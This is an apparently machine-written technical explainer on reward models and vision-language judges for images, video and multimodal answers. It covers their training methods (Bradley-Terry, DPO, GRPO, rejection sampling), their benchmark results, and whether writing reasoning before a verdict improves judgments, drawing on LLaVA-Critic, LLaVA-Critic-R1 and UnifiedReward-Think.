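# Reward models that reason or critique before scoring images, video and multimodal answers

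## How these reward models work and how they are tested

A reward model predicts how good people would find the output of another AI system. Developers use its predictions to train that system, select the best of several outputs, or compare systems. In visual AI, the outputs are generated images and videos, or answers to questions about an image. Older reward models output only a number, but many newer ones write an assessment before giving a score or choosing between outputs.

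In the basic task, a reward model gets a prompt and two images generated from it, and it does well if it picks the image a person picked. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 500,000 such human choices through a web app. Users typed a prompt, got two images, and either picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one.

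Suppose the prompt is "three red apples on a wooden table". Image A shows three apples in flat light, and image B shows four apples, beautifully lit. The person picks A because they wanted three apples.

### Scorers and judges

A scalar scorer takes the prompt and one image and outputs a number directly. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on their users' choices, is a simple example. One network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the image, and the score measures how well the two lists line up. If image A gets 2.0 and image B gets 1.0, the scorer has picked the right image, but nobody can tell from the two numbers whether the count of apples affected the scores.

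Several other scorers are similar to PickScore. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 137,000 expert comparisons and trained *ImageReward* on most of them. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2) on 645,090 human choices. For *VideoScore*, which rates video, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used 33,600 generated clips that people had rated on five aspects, plus 4,000 real clips with top marks.

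A judge is a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and produces text, used to score or compare outputs. Only some judges are specially trained for this. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) prints the instruction given to its judge, which must describe the images, give feedback, compare the two, state a conclusion, and only then output the letter A or B. In the apple example, it might write that image A shows three apples as the prompt asks, that image B shows four, and that A therefore follows the prompt more closely. The letter is the verdict, and everything before it is written reasoning, which many papers call "chain of thought". The parts of the reasoning that state the merits and faults of a particular image make up a critique.

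A scalar scorer can also be built on a vision-language model, with one extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into a number. A judge built on the same network instead generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on all the text so far, including the judge's own, so the critique is part of the judge's input when it produces its verdict.

Judges and scorers can work pointwise, scoring one output alone, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. Pointwise scoring needs fewer evaluations when there are many candidates. Eight images need eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. Pointwise scoring also yields a number that can serve directly as a training signal, but people seem to give better information when they compare. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators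 rate videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. A reward model trained on the comparisons predicted preferences better than one trained on the ratings, and adding more data did not close the gap. They attribute this to annotators still seeing differences between videos they had rated the same. Most scalar scorers therefore learn from pairs and then score outputs one at a time.

When a reward model scores generated images or video, the request is text and the output is visual, but when it scores answers about an image, the image is part of the question. Wang and colleagues give the example of a photo, the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?" and the answer "Yellow". To judge that answer, the reward model has to examine the photo in at least as much detail as the system that answered.

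### How they learn

Training usually starts from an existing model. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an input and the reply it should produce, then adjusts the model to make that reply more probable, token by token. A judge that writes needs example critiques to train on, and paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Distillation gets them from a stronger model instead. For example, the trainer can ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare pairs of images and explain its choices, then fine-tune a smaller model on the explanations. The smaller model is likely to pick up some of the stronger model's mistakes.

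Rejection sampling trains the judge on its own replies. The judge writes reasoning and a verdict for many pairs where the human choice is already known. The trainer discards every reply with the wrong verdict and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. This filter checks only the verdict. A random guess between two images is right half the time, so some of the remaining replies will contain bad reasoning, which the judge also learns.

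Scalar scorers learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss. It takes the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other, and turns that difference d into a predicted probability that people prefer the first, using the logistic function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred − score of other)

For the apples, the difference is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, the predicted preference for image A is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had picked image B, the same scores would give B a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would push B's score up and A's down. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same loss, and a 2.0 from such a scorer has no meaning by itself.

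The plain loss does not allow for ties. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with it often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators had called equal. They switched to a version that adds a tie as a third outcome, with a constant that controls how likely ties are. With the value they chose, the model predicts a tie with probability two-thirds when two videos have equal scores.

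Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from pairs, but without a separate scorer. It replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the model's own probability of producing each output, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. Training then makes the preferred output more probable and the other less probable. The model can be an image or video generator, or a judge trained on pairs of better and worse critiques. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call such methods efficient and stable but point out that they rely on a fixed set of pairs that does not adapt as the model changes.

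Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does adapt, because the model generates new answers throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, introduced it. An earlier method needed a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average.

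A judge's answer is written reasoning followed by a verdict, and a simple rule can supply the reward. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one point if the reasoning and the verdict are in the right places and another if the verdict matches the human choice. *MSRL* starts from the same two rewards. Both methods sample eight answers at a time.

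Take one such group for the apples. All eight answers are well formatted, three choose image A and five choose image B. The three correct answers get a reward of 2 and the five wrong ones get 1. The mean is 11/8 = 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

- correct answers: (2 − 1.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
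- wrong answers: (1 − 1.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

Training then makes the text of the three correct answers more probable and that of the five wrong ones less probable, weighted by these numbers. Two safeguards limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from a reference copy. The format point has no effect in this group because all eight answers earned it.

If all eight answers are correct, every reward is 2, which equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) write in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a unanimous group "teaches nothing". They give the probability of such a group as p^8 + (1 − p)^8, where p is the probability that the judge answers correctly. This is about 6% for a pair the judge gets right 70% of the time, and about 66% for a pair it gets right 95% of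 the time. GRPO is therefore mostly wasted on easy pairs, and trainers have good reason to save it for pairs on which the judge's answers vary.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all answers in a group get the same reward, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. A single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. In mathematics, a lone correct answer usually took some work to reach. A judge choosing between two letters, however, may reach the right one through a bad argument, and GRPO then reinforces that argument too.

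### How researchers measure agreement

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the output that people preferred, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs ties, and a judge that never calls a tie gets 60 of the other 80 right. Accuracy without ties excludes the 20 tied pairs, so the judge scores 60/80, or 75%. Accuracy with ties includes them and counts the judge as right on a tied pair only if it also calls a tie, so it scores 60%. Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when only the judge or only the people call a tie, so the same judge scores 70%.

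Accuracy also depends on how a test counts the judge's own ties. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of video reward models, counts them as errors. Under that rule, VisionReward, which ties on 21% of the pairs, ranks seventh of nine reward models. It ranks second if only the pairs it decided are counted. Accuracies from different papers are comparable only when the papers treat ties alike.

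People also disagree about which image is better. Pairs of ImageReward's annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. In HPSv2's test set, agreement ranged from about 62% to 93% depending on which two generators made the images, and was lower when the generators were close in quality. PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, by the half-point rule, while human "experts" (the researchers' friends and colleagues) did so 68.0% of the time. An accuracy in the seventies can therefore be close to the best possible on one test set but mediocre on another.

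The usual measure for pointwise scores is the Spearman rank correlation (SRCC), which compares the order of the outputs by predicted score with their order by average human rating. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. If a judge ranks four images correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the SRCC is 0.8. Only the order counts, so rating everything two points too high doesn't lower the SRCC. Some papers multiply the figure by 100, so the 77.1 that He and colleagues report for VideoScore on their own test set means 0.771.

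Three benchmarks recur across the research:

- VL-RewardBench contains pairs of answers about images, sorted into general questions, tests for hallucination (claims about things the image does not show) and reasoning problems.
- GenAI-Bench contains votes by users of GenAI-Arena, an open platform for comparing generators, on pairs of generated images and pairs of generated videos.
- VideoGen-RewardBench contains about 26,500 pairs of generated videos with human preference labels.

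Some papers report VL-RewardBench accuracy over all pairs, while others report the mean of the three category accuracies, and the two figures can differ by several points for the same judge. On the video half of GenAI-Bench, Li and colleagues could predict 74.1% of the labels just from knowing which two generators had made the videos. A judge can therefore score well there by recognising the stronger generator's general look, even if it picks up little of what happens in either clip.

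### Why writing first might help, or hurt

Producing text instead of a number does not seem to improve a reward model much by itself. For *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar scorer and a text-producing judge from the same base model on the same preference data. The judge learned only from the preference labels, with no written reasoning to imitate. It did slightly better than the scorer on VL-RewardBench (66.6% against 64.3%) and slightly worse on GenAI-Bench's images (70.2% against 72.3%). Any larger gain would have to come from the text a judge writes before its verdict, or from training that uses that text.

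Writing out the reasoning before scoring is useful because it breaks one overall judgment into parts. A person or another program can check a claim such as "Image B shows four apples" against the picture, and the judge itself can use the claim to reach its verdict. A scalar scorer has to combine the count, the lighting and everything else into a single number in one step. A developer who disagrees with a written verdict can also see where it went wrong.

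Wang and colleagues present one sample of the *MSRL* judge's output as a success, but the reasons it gives are shaky. The question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both answers name the barrier in front of it. The judge picks answer A. Its critique marks answer B down for unsupported assumptions, including the building's historic significance, yet its own earlier description of the photo calls the building "historic". The critique also credits A with avoiding unnecessary assumptions, just after noting that A should avoid speculating about construction work. People may well prefer A anyway, but a scalar score alone would not have revealed these problems in the reasoning.

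Writing before judging can also make a verdict worse, because the verdict depends on the text before it and a false sentence can mislead it. Pan and colleagues describe language models' written reasoning as full of inconsistencies and factual errors, and a judge of images can also misread the picture. Suppose it miscounts and writes that image A shows four apples, which is a perceptual error (a misreading of the image). Both images now seem to have the wrong number of apples, so the judge picks B for its better lighting. The steps after the miscount are sensible, but the verdict is poorly grounded, meaning that it depends too little on what the image shows. A scalar scorer can misread the image too, but it doesn't write the mistake down and then reason from it.

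Li and colleagues cut video clips into six segments, shuffled the segments, and tested whether reward models and judges would score the original above the shuffled copy. Human raters preferred the original in every pair they saw. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model used as a judge without special training, preferred it in 58.9% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A judge with that weakness could still write several confident sentences about the motion when asked for a critique.

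## LLaVA-Critic: a judge trained to justify its scores

LLaVA-Critic, released in October 2024, was the first open model built as a general-purpose judge of answers about images. At the time, researchers who wanted a model to mark such answers usually paid for one of OpenAI's GPT models. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a free substitute by training an open vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, to reproduce judgments written by GPT-4o. They trained two sizes, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Later judges score higher, but one of them, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it chooses, reuses 30,000 of LLaVA-Critic's training samples.

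### Two kinds of training data

The training set has about 113,000 samples covering 46,000 images. About 73,000 of the samples are pointwise. For each of these, GPT-4o received an image, a question and a model's answer, and returned a score with a justification. The scoring instructions follow those of seven existing benchmarks, so the scales vary. MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, is scored from 0 to 6, while WildVision-Bench has five grades, from much worse to much better than a reference answer.

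The other 40,000 samples are pairs of answers that already had a preference label. About 25,000 come from the VLFeedback dataset, whose labels came from GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. The rest come from two datasets with human labels. GPT-4o then wrote reasons for each existing preference.

In the pairwise data, the preference label was fixed before GPT-4o wrote the reason for it. Suppose a photo shows four boats, one answer counts three, the other counts four, and the label wrongly favours "three". GPT-4o still has to argue for "three", and LLaVA-Critic learns to write similar arguments. In the pointwise data, GPT-4o chose the score itself, and whether the score or the justification came first depended on the prompt. Xiong and colleagues print one prompt that asks for the score first.

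### Justifying a verdict and reasoning towards one

Written reasoning can affect a score only if the judge writes it before the score. A justification written afterward still gives readers information, and learning to write one may improve the judge during training.

The most direct evidence on whether the critique or the verdict should come first is from judges that read only text. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, and used the verdicts as rewards to train small language models. The judges wrote the critique first, the verdict first, or the verdict alone. Verdict-first produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other two formats won or tied in three each. The advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues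 suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict that agrees with it.

Many of these differences are no larger than the spread between repeated runs. A critique written after the verdict cannot have affected it, so where this judge did better with a verdict followed by a critique than with a verdict alone, the cause must be the wording of the instruction or chance.

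*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found evidence for the opposite. It tested whether judges' pairwise choices still matched the scores they gave each answer separately when they no longer wrote an explanation before deciding. On easy comparisons, most judges became less consistent. On hard ones, the weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake twice, and the "weak" judge here had 30 billion parameters, ten times as many as Qwen2.5-3B. Both results could be right, though neither involves an image.

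### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

Xiong and colleagues first measured how closely LLaVA-Critic matched its teacher, GPT-4o. They collected 14,174 answers by 13 models on seven benchmarks and computed the Pearson correlation between GPT-4o's scores and each judge's. Pearson correlation, like SRCC, runs from -1 to 1, but it uses the scores themselves and not only their order. To measure agreement with people, they used MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgments on 7,756 individually rated answers and 5,719 pairs. LLaVA-Critic had not seen the benchmark's prompts in training.

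| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o (seven benchmarks) | Correlation with people (MLLM-as-a-Judge) | Preference accuracy, ties excluded (MLLM-as-a-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before critic training | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, before critic training | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% |
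| GPT-4o | not applicable | 0.439 | 73.6% |

The small model improved a lot on every measure. Some of that gain probably came from learning to use the scale, because the untrained model often repeated one score, such as 6 on MMHal-Bench, and a constant score can't correlate with anything. The large model's correlation with human judgments also rose, but its preference accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

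High agreement with GPT-4o says surprisingly little about agreement with people. Take the 72B judge's correlation with GPT-4o, 0.754, and GPT-4o's correlation with people, 0.439, and pretend that both describe the same set of answers. The product is 0.33, and that would be the judge's correlation with people if its departures from GPT-4o had nothing to do with human opinion. Those departures could also lean towards human opinion or away from it. The mathematics of correlation allows any value within

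0.754 × 0.439 ± √((1 − 0.754²)(1 − 0.439²)) = 0.33 ± 0.59

or from about -0.26 to 0.92. Only a comparison with people can narrow that range, and the measured value was 0.393. So LLaVA-Critic is a good copy of a judge that itself agrees only moderately with people on this benchmark.

LLaVA-Critic-72B did match its teacher, GPT-4o, on another set of human choices. The test used about 2,000 pairs of answers from WildVision Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. With ties excluded, LLaVA-Critic-72B agreed with the users' votes 73.6% of the time and GPT-4o 73.4%.

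Two critics built on LLaVA-OneVision scored below the 70% or more reported above when tested on an outside benchmark, *VL-RewardBench* (2024). The pointwise critic reached 52.9% and the pairwise critic 47.4%, which was 14.7 and 9.2 points better than the model before critic training. These figures cover only the pairs where the pointwise scores could be read from the output. Most of the benchmark consists of pairs that a group of small models had all misjudged, with labels then checked by people, so a model can score well below 50%. GPT-4o scored 65.8% over all pairs.

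### Using the judge to train other models

LLaVA-Critic can also supply the preferences for direct preference optimization (DPO). The model in training writes K answers to a question about an image, and LLaVA-Critic compares them in every ordered pair, so A against B and B against A are separate comparisons. That makes K(K − 1) comparisons, or 20 for the five answers Xiong and colleagues used. Each comparison yields a number a_ij, the score of answer j relative to answer i. *LLaVA-Critic* (2025), the version published at the CVPR conference, gives the reward of answer i as

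r_i = Σ a_ki − Σ a_il

where k and l each run over all the other answers. The first sum collects how answer i scored relative to the others, and the second subtracts how the others scored relative to it.

Suppose there are three answers, and a positive number means that the second answer in a comparison is better. LLaVA-Critic gives a_AB = −2, a_BA = 1, a_AC = −3, a_CA = 3, a_BC = −1 and a_CB = 0. Then:

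- r_A = (1 + 3) − (−2 − 3) = 9
- r_B = (−2 + 0) − (1 − 1) = −2
- r_C = (−3 − 1) − (3 + 0) = −7

A becomes the preferred answer, C becomes the rejected one, and B is not used. The subtraction also removes a simple kind of position bias. If the judge always gave the second answer one extra point, both sums would rise by the same amount and the rewards would not change.

After each round of DPO, the improved model writes new answers and the process repeats, for three rounds in all. This raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of everyday questions about images, from 90.7 to 100.3, and its score on WildVision-Bench from 54.0 to 67.3.

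Xiong and colleagues got most of that gain without LLaVA-Critic. When they used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, without critic training, to judge its own answers, the two scores reached 98.6 and 66.6. On five of the six benchmarks, this gave more than 80% of the improvement that LLaVA-Critic did. The LLaVA-RLHF reward model, which was trained on human preferences, scored higher than LLaVA-Critic on the hallucination test (4.01 against 3.91) but lower on the other five benchmarks.

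Another problem is that GPT models score the benchmarks. LLaVA-Critic learned to imitate GPT-4o's scores under several of the instructions the benchmarks use, so part of the improvement may come from learning what GPT models score highly.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1: the same pairs without GPT-4o's reasons

In August 2025, an overlapping team released *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They kept the 40,000 pairs and their labels but discarded GPT-4o's reasons, which had made LLaVA-Critic distinctive, partly because they feared the model would become a passive copy of GPT. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, with GRPO. The judge must write its reasoning before its choice. It receives a reward of 0.9 for a correct choice and 0.1 for a correct format, and nothing checks the reasoning itself.

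GPT-4V's preferences still account for about 25,000 of the labels, but the judge now had to reach them through its own reasoning.

The ablations compare several ways of using the data. MM-RLHF, the second test here, is another set of answer pairs.

| Judge, all from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Untrained, told to reason first | 52.1 | 71.8 |
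| GRPO, rewarded for format only | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Supervised on all 113,000 samples with GPT-4o's reasons (three variants) | 51.6 to 52.5 | 71.5 to 72.9 |
| The same supervised training, then GRPO | 56.8 to 57.9 | 71.2 to 77.0 |
| GRPO only (LLaVA-Critic-R1) | 61.5 | 74.7 |

Neither training the judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasons nor telling it to reason changed its benchmark scores much. Training it on the pairs with GRPO added about 11 points on VL-RewardBench and 3 on MM-RLHF. However, one variant that started with imitation had the best MM-RLHF score in the table.

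The table doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the gain. Wang's team didn't train a judge with the same reward for correct choices but have it answer at once, so the benefit of writing first can't be separated from the benefit of GRPO. Four other models in the paper, trained from the same base model to reason through visual problems, also reasoned before giving a verdict. On VL-RewardBench, three of them did worse than the base model, and one of those, Vision-R1, scored only 29.3. Learning to reason at length about problems evidently isn't enough to make a model a good judge.

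Training to judge helped the model answer questions. LLaVA-Critic-R1 improved on its base model by 5.7% on average over 26 benchmarks. It could also judge its own answers, choosing one from 128 attempts at each question in a knockout. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, this raised accuracy from 30.6% to 44.1%. At least one of the 128 attempts was right for 97.7% of the problems, some no doubt by luck, so the model still often failed to pick a correct answer when there was one.

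### MM-CRITIC: how good are the critiques?

All the figures so far concern verdicts. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tries to grade the critiques as well. Its benchmark has 4,471 answers by models of varying strength on more than 500 kinds of task. Given the correct or reference answer, GPT-4o marked each one for correctness and quality and wrote a reference critique. Each tested model then judged whether the answer was correct and wrote its own critique, which GPT-4.1 graded from 0 to 10 against the reference critique, which counted as an 8.

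OpenAI's o4-mini judged correctness most accurately, at 90.0%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best critiques, averaging 8.5. The gap between the two skills is most obvious in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that LLaVA-Critic-R1 started from. Its accuracy on correctness was close to GPT-4o's (77.7% against 83.0%), but its critiques averaged only 4.8 against GPT-4o's 7.5. If training rewards only the verdict, a model like this can get most of the reward while writing poor critiques.

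Models had the most trouble choosing between two answers when they were close in quality. Given one medium and one good answer, GPT-4o chose the better one 58.9% of the time, even though it had rated the answers itself, and Grok-2 did so 47.5% of the time. Models also found it harder to correct a flawed answer than to criticise one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.5 for criticism and 7.8 for correction, while o4-mini scored 7.9 and 6.2.

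The critique scores need some discounting because no person graded the critiques. Zeng and colleagues repeated part of the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the references and Claude Sonnet 4 grading the critiques, and the ranking of five models hardly changed, which makes bias towards GPT models less likely. Length is a bigger worry, because GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher scores. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL outscored the 72-billion-parameter version by 8.2 to 6.9, although it was no better at deciding correctness (82.9% against 83.4%). Longer critiques may be more thorough, but training a model with these scores as the reward would probably produce longer critiques whether or not they were more accurate about the image.

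## UnifiedReward-Think: a judge trained to reason before it chooses

UnifiedReward-Think was released in May 2025, three months before LLaVA-Critic-R1. Both models reason before they choose, but UnifiedReward-Think judges generated images and videos as well as answers about them. Its developers tested it with the reasoning switched off. They also used GRPO to train a judge that answers immediately, a control missing from the LLaVA-Critic-R1 work.

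Yibin Wang of Fudan University led the work on UnifiedReward-Think, its predecessor UnifiedReward and its successor UnifiedReward-Flex. *MSRL*, a later method that builds on similar ideas, comes from Chenglong Wang of Northeastern University in Shenyang.

### UnifiedReward: one judge for four tasks

Most reward models before 2025, including LLaVA-Critic, PickScore and VideoScore, covered a single task. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to judge generated images, generated videos and answers about either. They started from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, as LLaVA-Critic-7B did, and used about 236,000 samples from eight existing datasets: about 69,000 on generated images, 67,000 on generated videos, and 50,000 each on answers about images and answers about videos. They call this a human preference dataset, although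 the samples on answers about images come from LLaVA-Critic, where GPT models supplied most of the scores and labels.

UnifiedReward is trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a pair of outputs, the target is a sentence stating which one is better. Where a dataset included justifications, UnifiedReward learned to produce those too, so it could already explain its choices briefly. It takes about one second to answer directly and about three to answer with a brief justification.

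Training on all four tasks at once helped. A version trained only to judge answers about images scored 47.4% on VL-RewardBench, against 66.1% for the full model. On GenAI-Bench's images, a version trained only on generated images scored 64.0%, against 70.9%. The single-task versions had fewer training steps, so Wang and colleagues repeated their data to match the number of steps, but this raised the scores only to 49.0% and 65.0%. That control equalises the steps but not the number of different examples, so a smaller run is better evidence. With 10,000 samples per task, 40,000 in all, the mixed model reached 58.1% on VL-RewardBench, well above the version trained on 50,000 samples of that task alone. On generated images, the smaller run scored 62.1%, slightly below the single-task version, so mixing tasks doesn't always make up for having less data on the task being tested.

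UnifiedReward can both compare and score images, and its developers use both abilities to collect training pairs for image generators. A generator makes ten images for a prompt, and UnifiedReward compares them in five pairs, then scores all ten separately. The highest-scoring winner becomes the preferred image and the lowest-scoring loser the rejected one, and the generator trains on such pairs with DPO. When Wang and colleagues tried this on SDXL, its PickScore rating rose from 57.8 to 68.3, compared with 62.9 with only the comparisons and 60.9 with only the scores. PickScore is itself a reward model, so the gain reflects agreement between two models rather than human ratings.

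### Three stages of training

For UnifiedReward-Think, Wang and colleagues took the finished UnifiedReward and taught it to write long reasoning before its verdict.

Training began with distillation. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for pairs of generated images, and UnifiedReward learned to imitate 5,000 of these samples. This stage was meant to teach the format and structure of the reasoning, and it used no videos or answers about images.

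The next stage was rejection sampling on all four tasks. The trainers hoped a model that had learned to reason about pairs of images could also reason sensibly about videos and written answers.

The last stage used GRPO to train the model on the pairs it had got wrong, with one reward point for following the format and one for choosing correctly. This reserves GRPO for the harder pairs.

Keeping only the pairs the judge fails on also raises the share of bad labels, since a judge can "fail" because the label is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the judge picks the truly better output 80% of the time. It will disagree with 18 of the 90 good labels and 8 of the 10 bad ones. Bad labels then make up 8 of the 26 pairs left for GRPO, or 31%, up from 10% of the original data. The real share of bad labels is unknown, but people disagree about image pairs often enough for this to matter.

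| Version | VL-RewardBench, accuracy over all pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, the starting point | 67.5 |
| UnifiedReward after GRPO with no written reasoning | 69.0 |
| After distillation from GPT-4o | 66.9 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 |
| After GRPO (the finished UnifiedReward-Think) | 73.8 |

Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning made the judge slightly worse, which fits the LLaVA-Critic-R1 result that imitation barely changed the scores. Rejection sampling supplied most of the gain, 5.2 points, and GRPO added another 1.7. Rejection sampling probably helped by giving the judge practice at writing reasoning that ended in the right choice, rather than new information about what people like, because UnifiedReward had already trained on a lot of preference data of the same kind, including LLaVA-Critic's.

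On GenAI-Bench, accuracy rose more on pairs of videos, from 77.2% to 82.3%, than on pairs of images, from 70.9% to 72.5%.

### Which questions improved

Nearly all of the gain that Wang and colleagues report on VL-RewardBench is in hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. It rose only from 76.5% to 77.9% on general questions and from 65.1% to 66.0% on reasoning problems. A natural explanation is that a hallucination pair depends on whether some claim about the image is true, and a judge that writes out its reasoning can check the claims one at a time. A reasoning pair may require the judge to solve the problem itself, and learning which answers people prefer doesn't teach it to do that.

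However, the general and hallucination labels may be swapped. In their earlier paper, Wang and colleagues give UnifiedReward 60.6% on general questions and 78.4% on hallucination, nearly the reverse of the 76.5% and 58.1% above. As a rough check, the earlier paper's results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro imply that hallucination pairs make up a little under 60% of the benchmark and general questions about 14%. With those weights, UnifiedReward-Think's category figures average about 72% as labelled and about 74% with the two swapped, compared with a reported overall accuracy of 73.8%.

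That suggests the labels are swapped, but UnifiedReward's own figures fit neither order, so the evidence isn't conclusive. If they are swapped, the large gain was on general questions, and the judge was already good at spotting hallucinations before it learned to reason. The gain on reasoning problems is small either way.

### Answering without writing

Wang and colleagues then asked the finished UnifiedReward-Think for a verdict with no reasoning before it.

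| Judge | VL-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, reasoning first | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 |

The judge kept 5.6 of the 6.3 points it had gained on VL-RewardBench, 4.4 of the 5.1 on videos, and 1.0 of the 1.6 on images. Images lost the largest share of their gain, but that was only 0.6 points. So on these tests, most of the benefit of written reasoning comes from training with it, and very little from writing it when the judge is in use.

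The control, trained with GRPO on choices without reasoning, gained 1.5 points on VL-RewardBench. A judge trained with reasoning but answering directly scored 4.1 points higher than the control, and writing out the reasoning added another 0.7. The 4.1 points can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the control had only GRPO, while the judge trained with reasoning also went through rejection sampling. A cleaner control would go through the same stages on the same pairs with the reasoning removed.

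Wang and colleagues expected something like this, proposing that a model that has learned to reason in writing also reasons implicitly when it answers directly. This is at least plausible, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the verdict. To make the sentence "image B shows four apples" more probable for the right image, training has to improve how the network represents the number of apples, and that improvement remains when the network outputs only a letter. The accuracies are compatible with this account but don't demonstrate it.

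The result is convenient for anyone using the judge to train a generator, because such training needs many comparisons and a bare verdict takes much less compute to generate than several paragraphs of explanation. However, the developer loses the explanation, which is the part a person could check.

The written text could still influence the verdict. Two modes with accuracies of 73.1% and 73.8% could disagree on anywhere from 0.7% to 53% of pairs, depending on how much their errors overlap, so the text might correct some verdicts and spoil almost as many others. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes, as researchers have since done for image quality.

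### Does a correct choice vouch for the reasoning?

Neither rejection sampling nor GRPO checks the claims made in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the verdict follows from the reasoning, so rewarding a correct choice also rewards the reasoning that led to it. Over many sampled answers, sound ways of reasoning should then become more common.

The argument holds only if sound reasoning reaches the right choice clearly more often than unsound reasoning does, which is doubtful when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose half of the judge's answers use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and are right 50% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 45 sound ones and 25 unsound ones get the reward, so about 36% of the rewarded answers rest on bad reasoning. On average, training still moves the judge toward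 sound reasoning, but slowly and with a lot of noise.

The argument also needs the verdict to depend on the reasoning. The result on answering without writing gives some reason to doubt this. If the judge does nearly as well with no text, it may often choose from the images alone and then write reasoning that leads to that choice. A correct verdict would then be only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

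The GenAI-Bench accuracies above also leave out every pair that people called a tie. Wang and colleagues reported the original UnifiedReward's accuracy both ways, and including ties lowered it from 70.9% to 54.8% on images and from 77.2% to 60.7% on videos. Ties matter in training because a generator often produces several nearly identical images for one prompt, and a judge that must always pick a winner will reward negligible differences.

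The choice of base model also mattered at least as much as the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained plain UnifiedReward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it scored 77.7% on VL-RewardBench, 76.0% on GenAI-Bench's images and 82.5% on its videos. UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons but is built on the older LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored lower on all three, though only by 0.2 points on videos. Reasoning might also improve a judge built on the better base, but comparing a judge that reasons with one that doesn't is uninformative unless both start from the same model.

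### UnifiedReward-Flex: criteria that suit the prompt

UnifiedReward-Think uses the same checklist for every prompt. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, consider this a weakness because people care about different things in a portrait than in a fight scene. "Personalized" in the title means adapted to the prompt and the images, not to an individual user.

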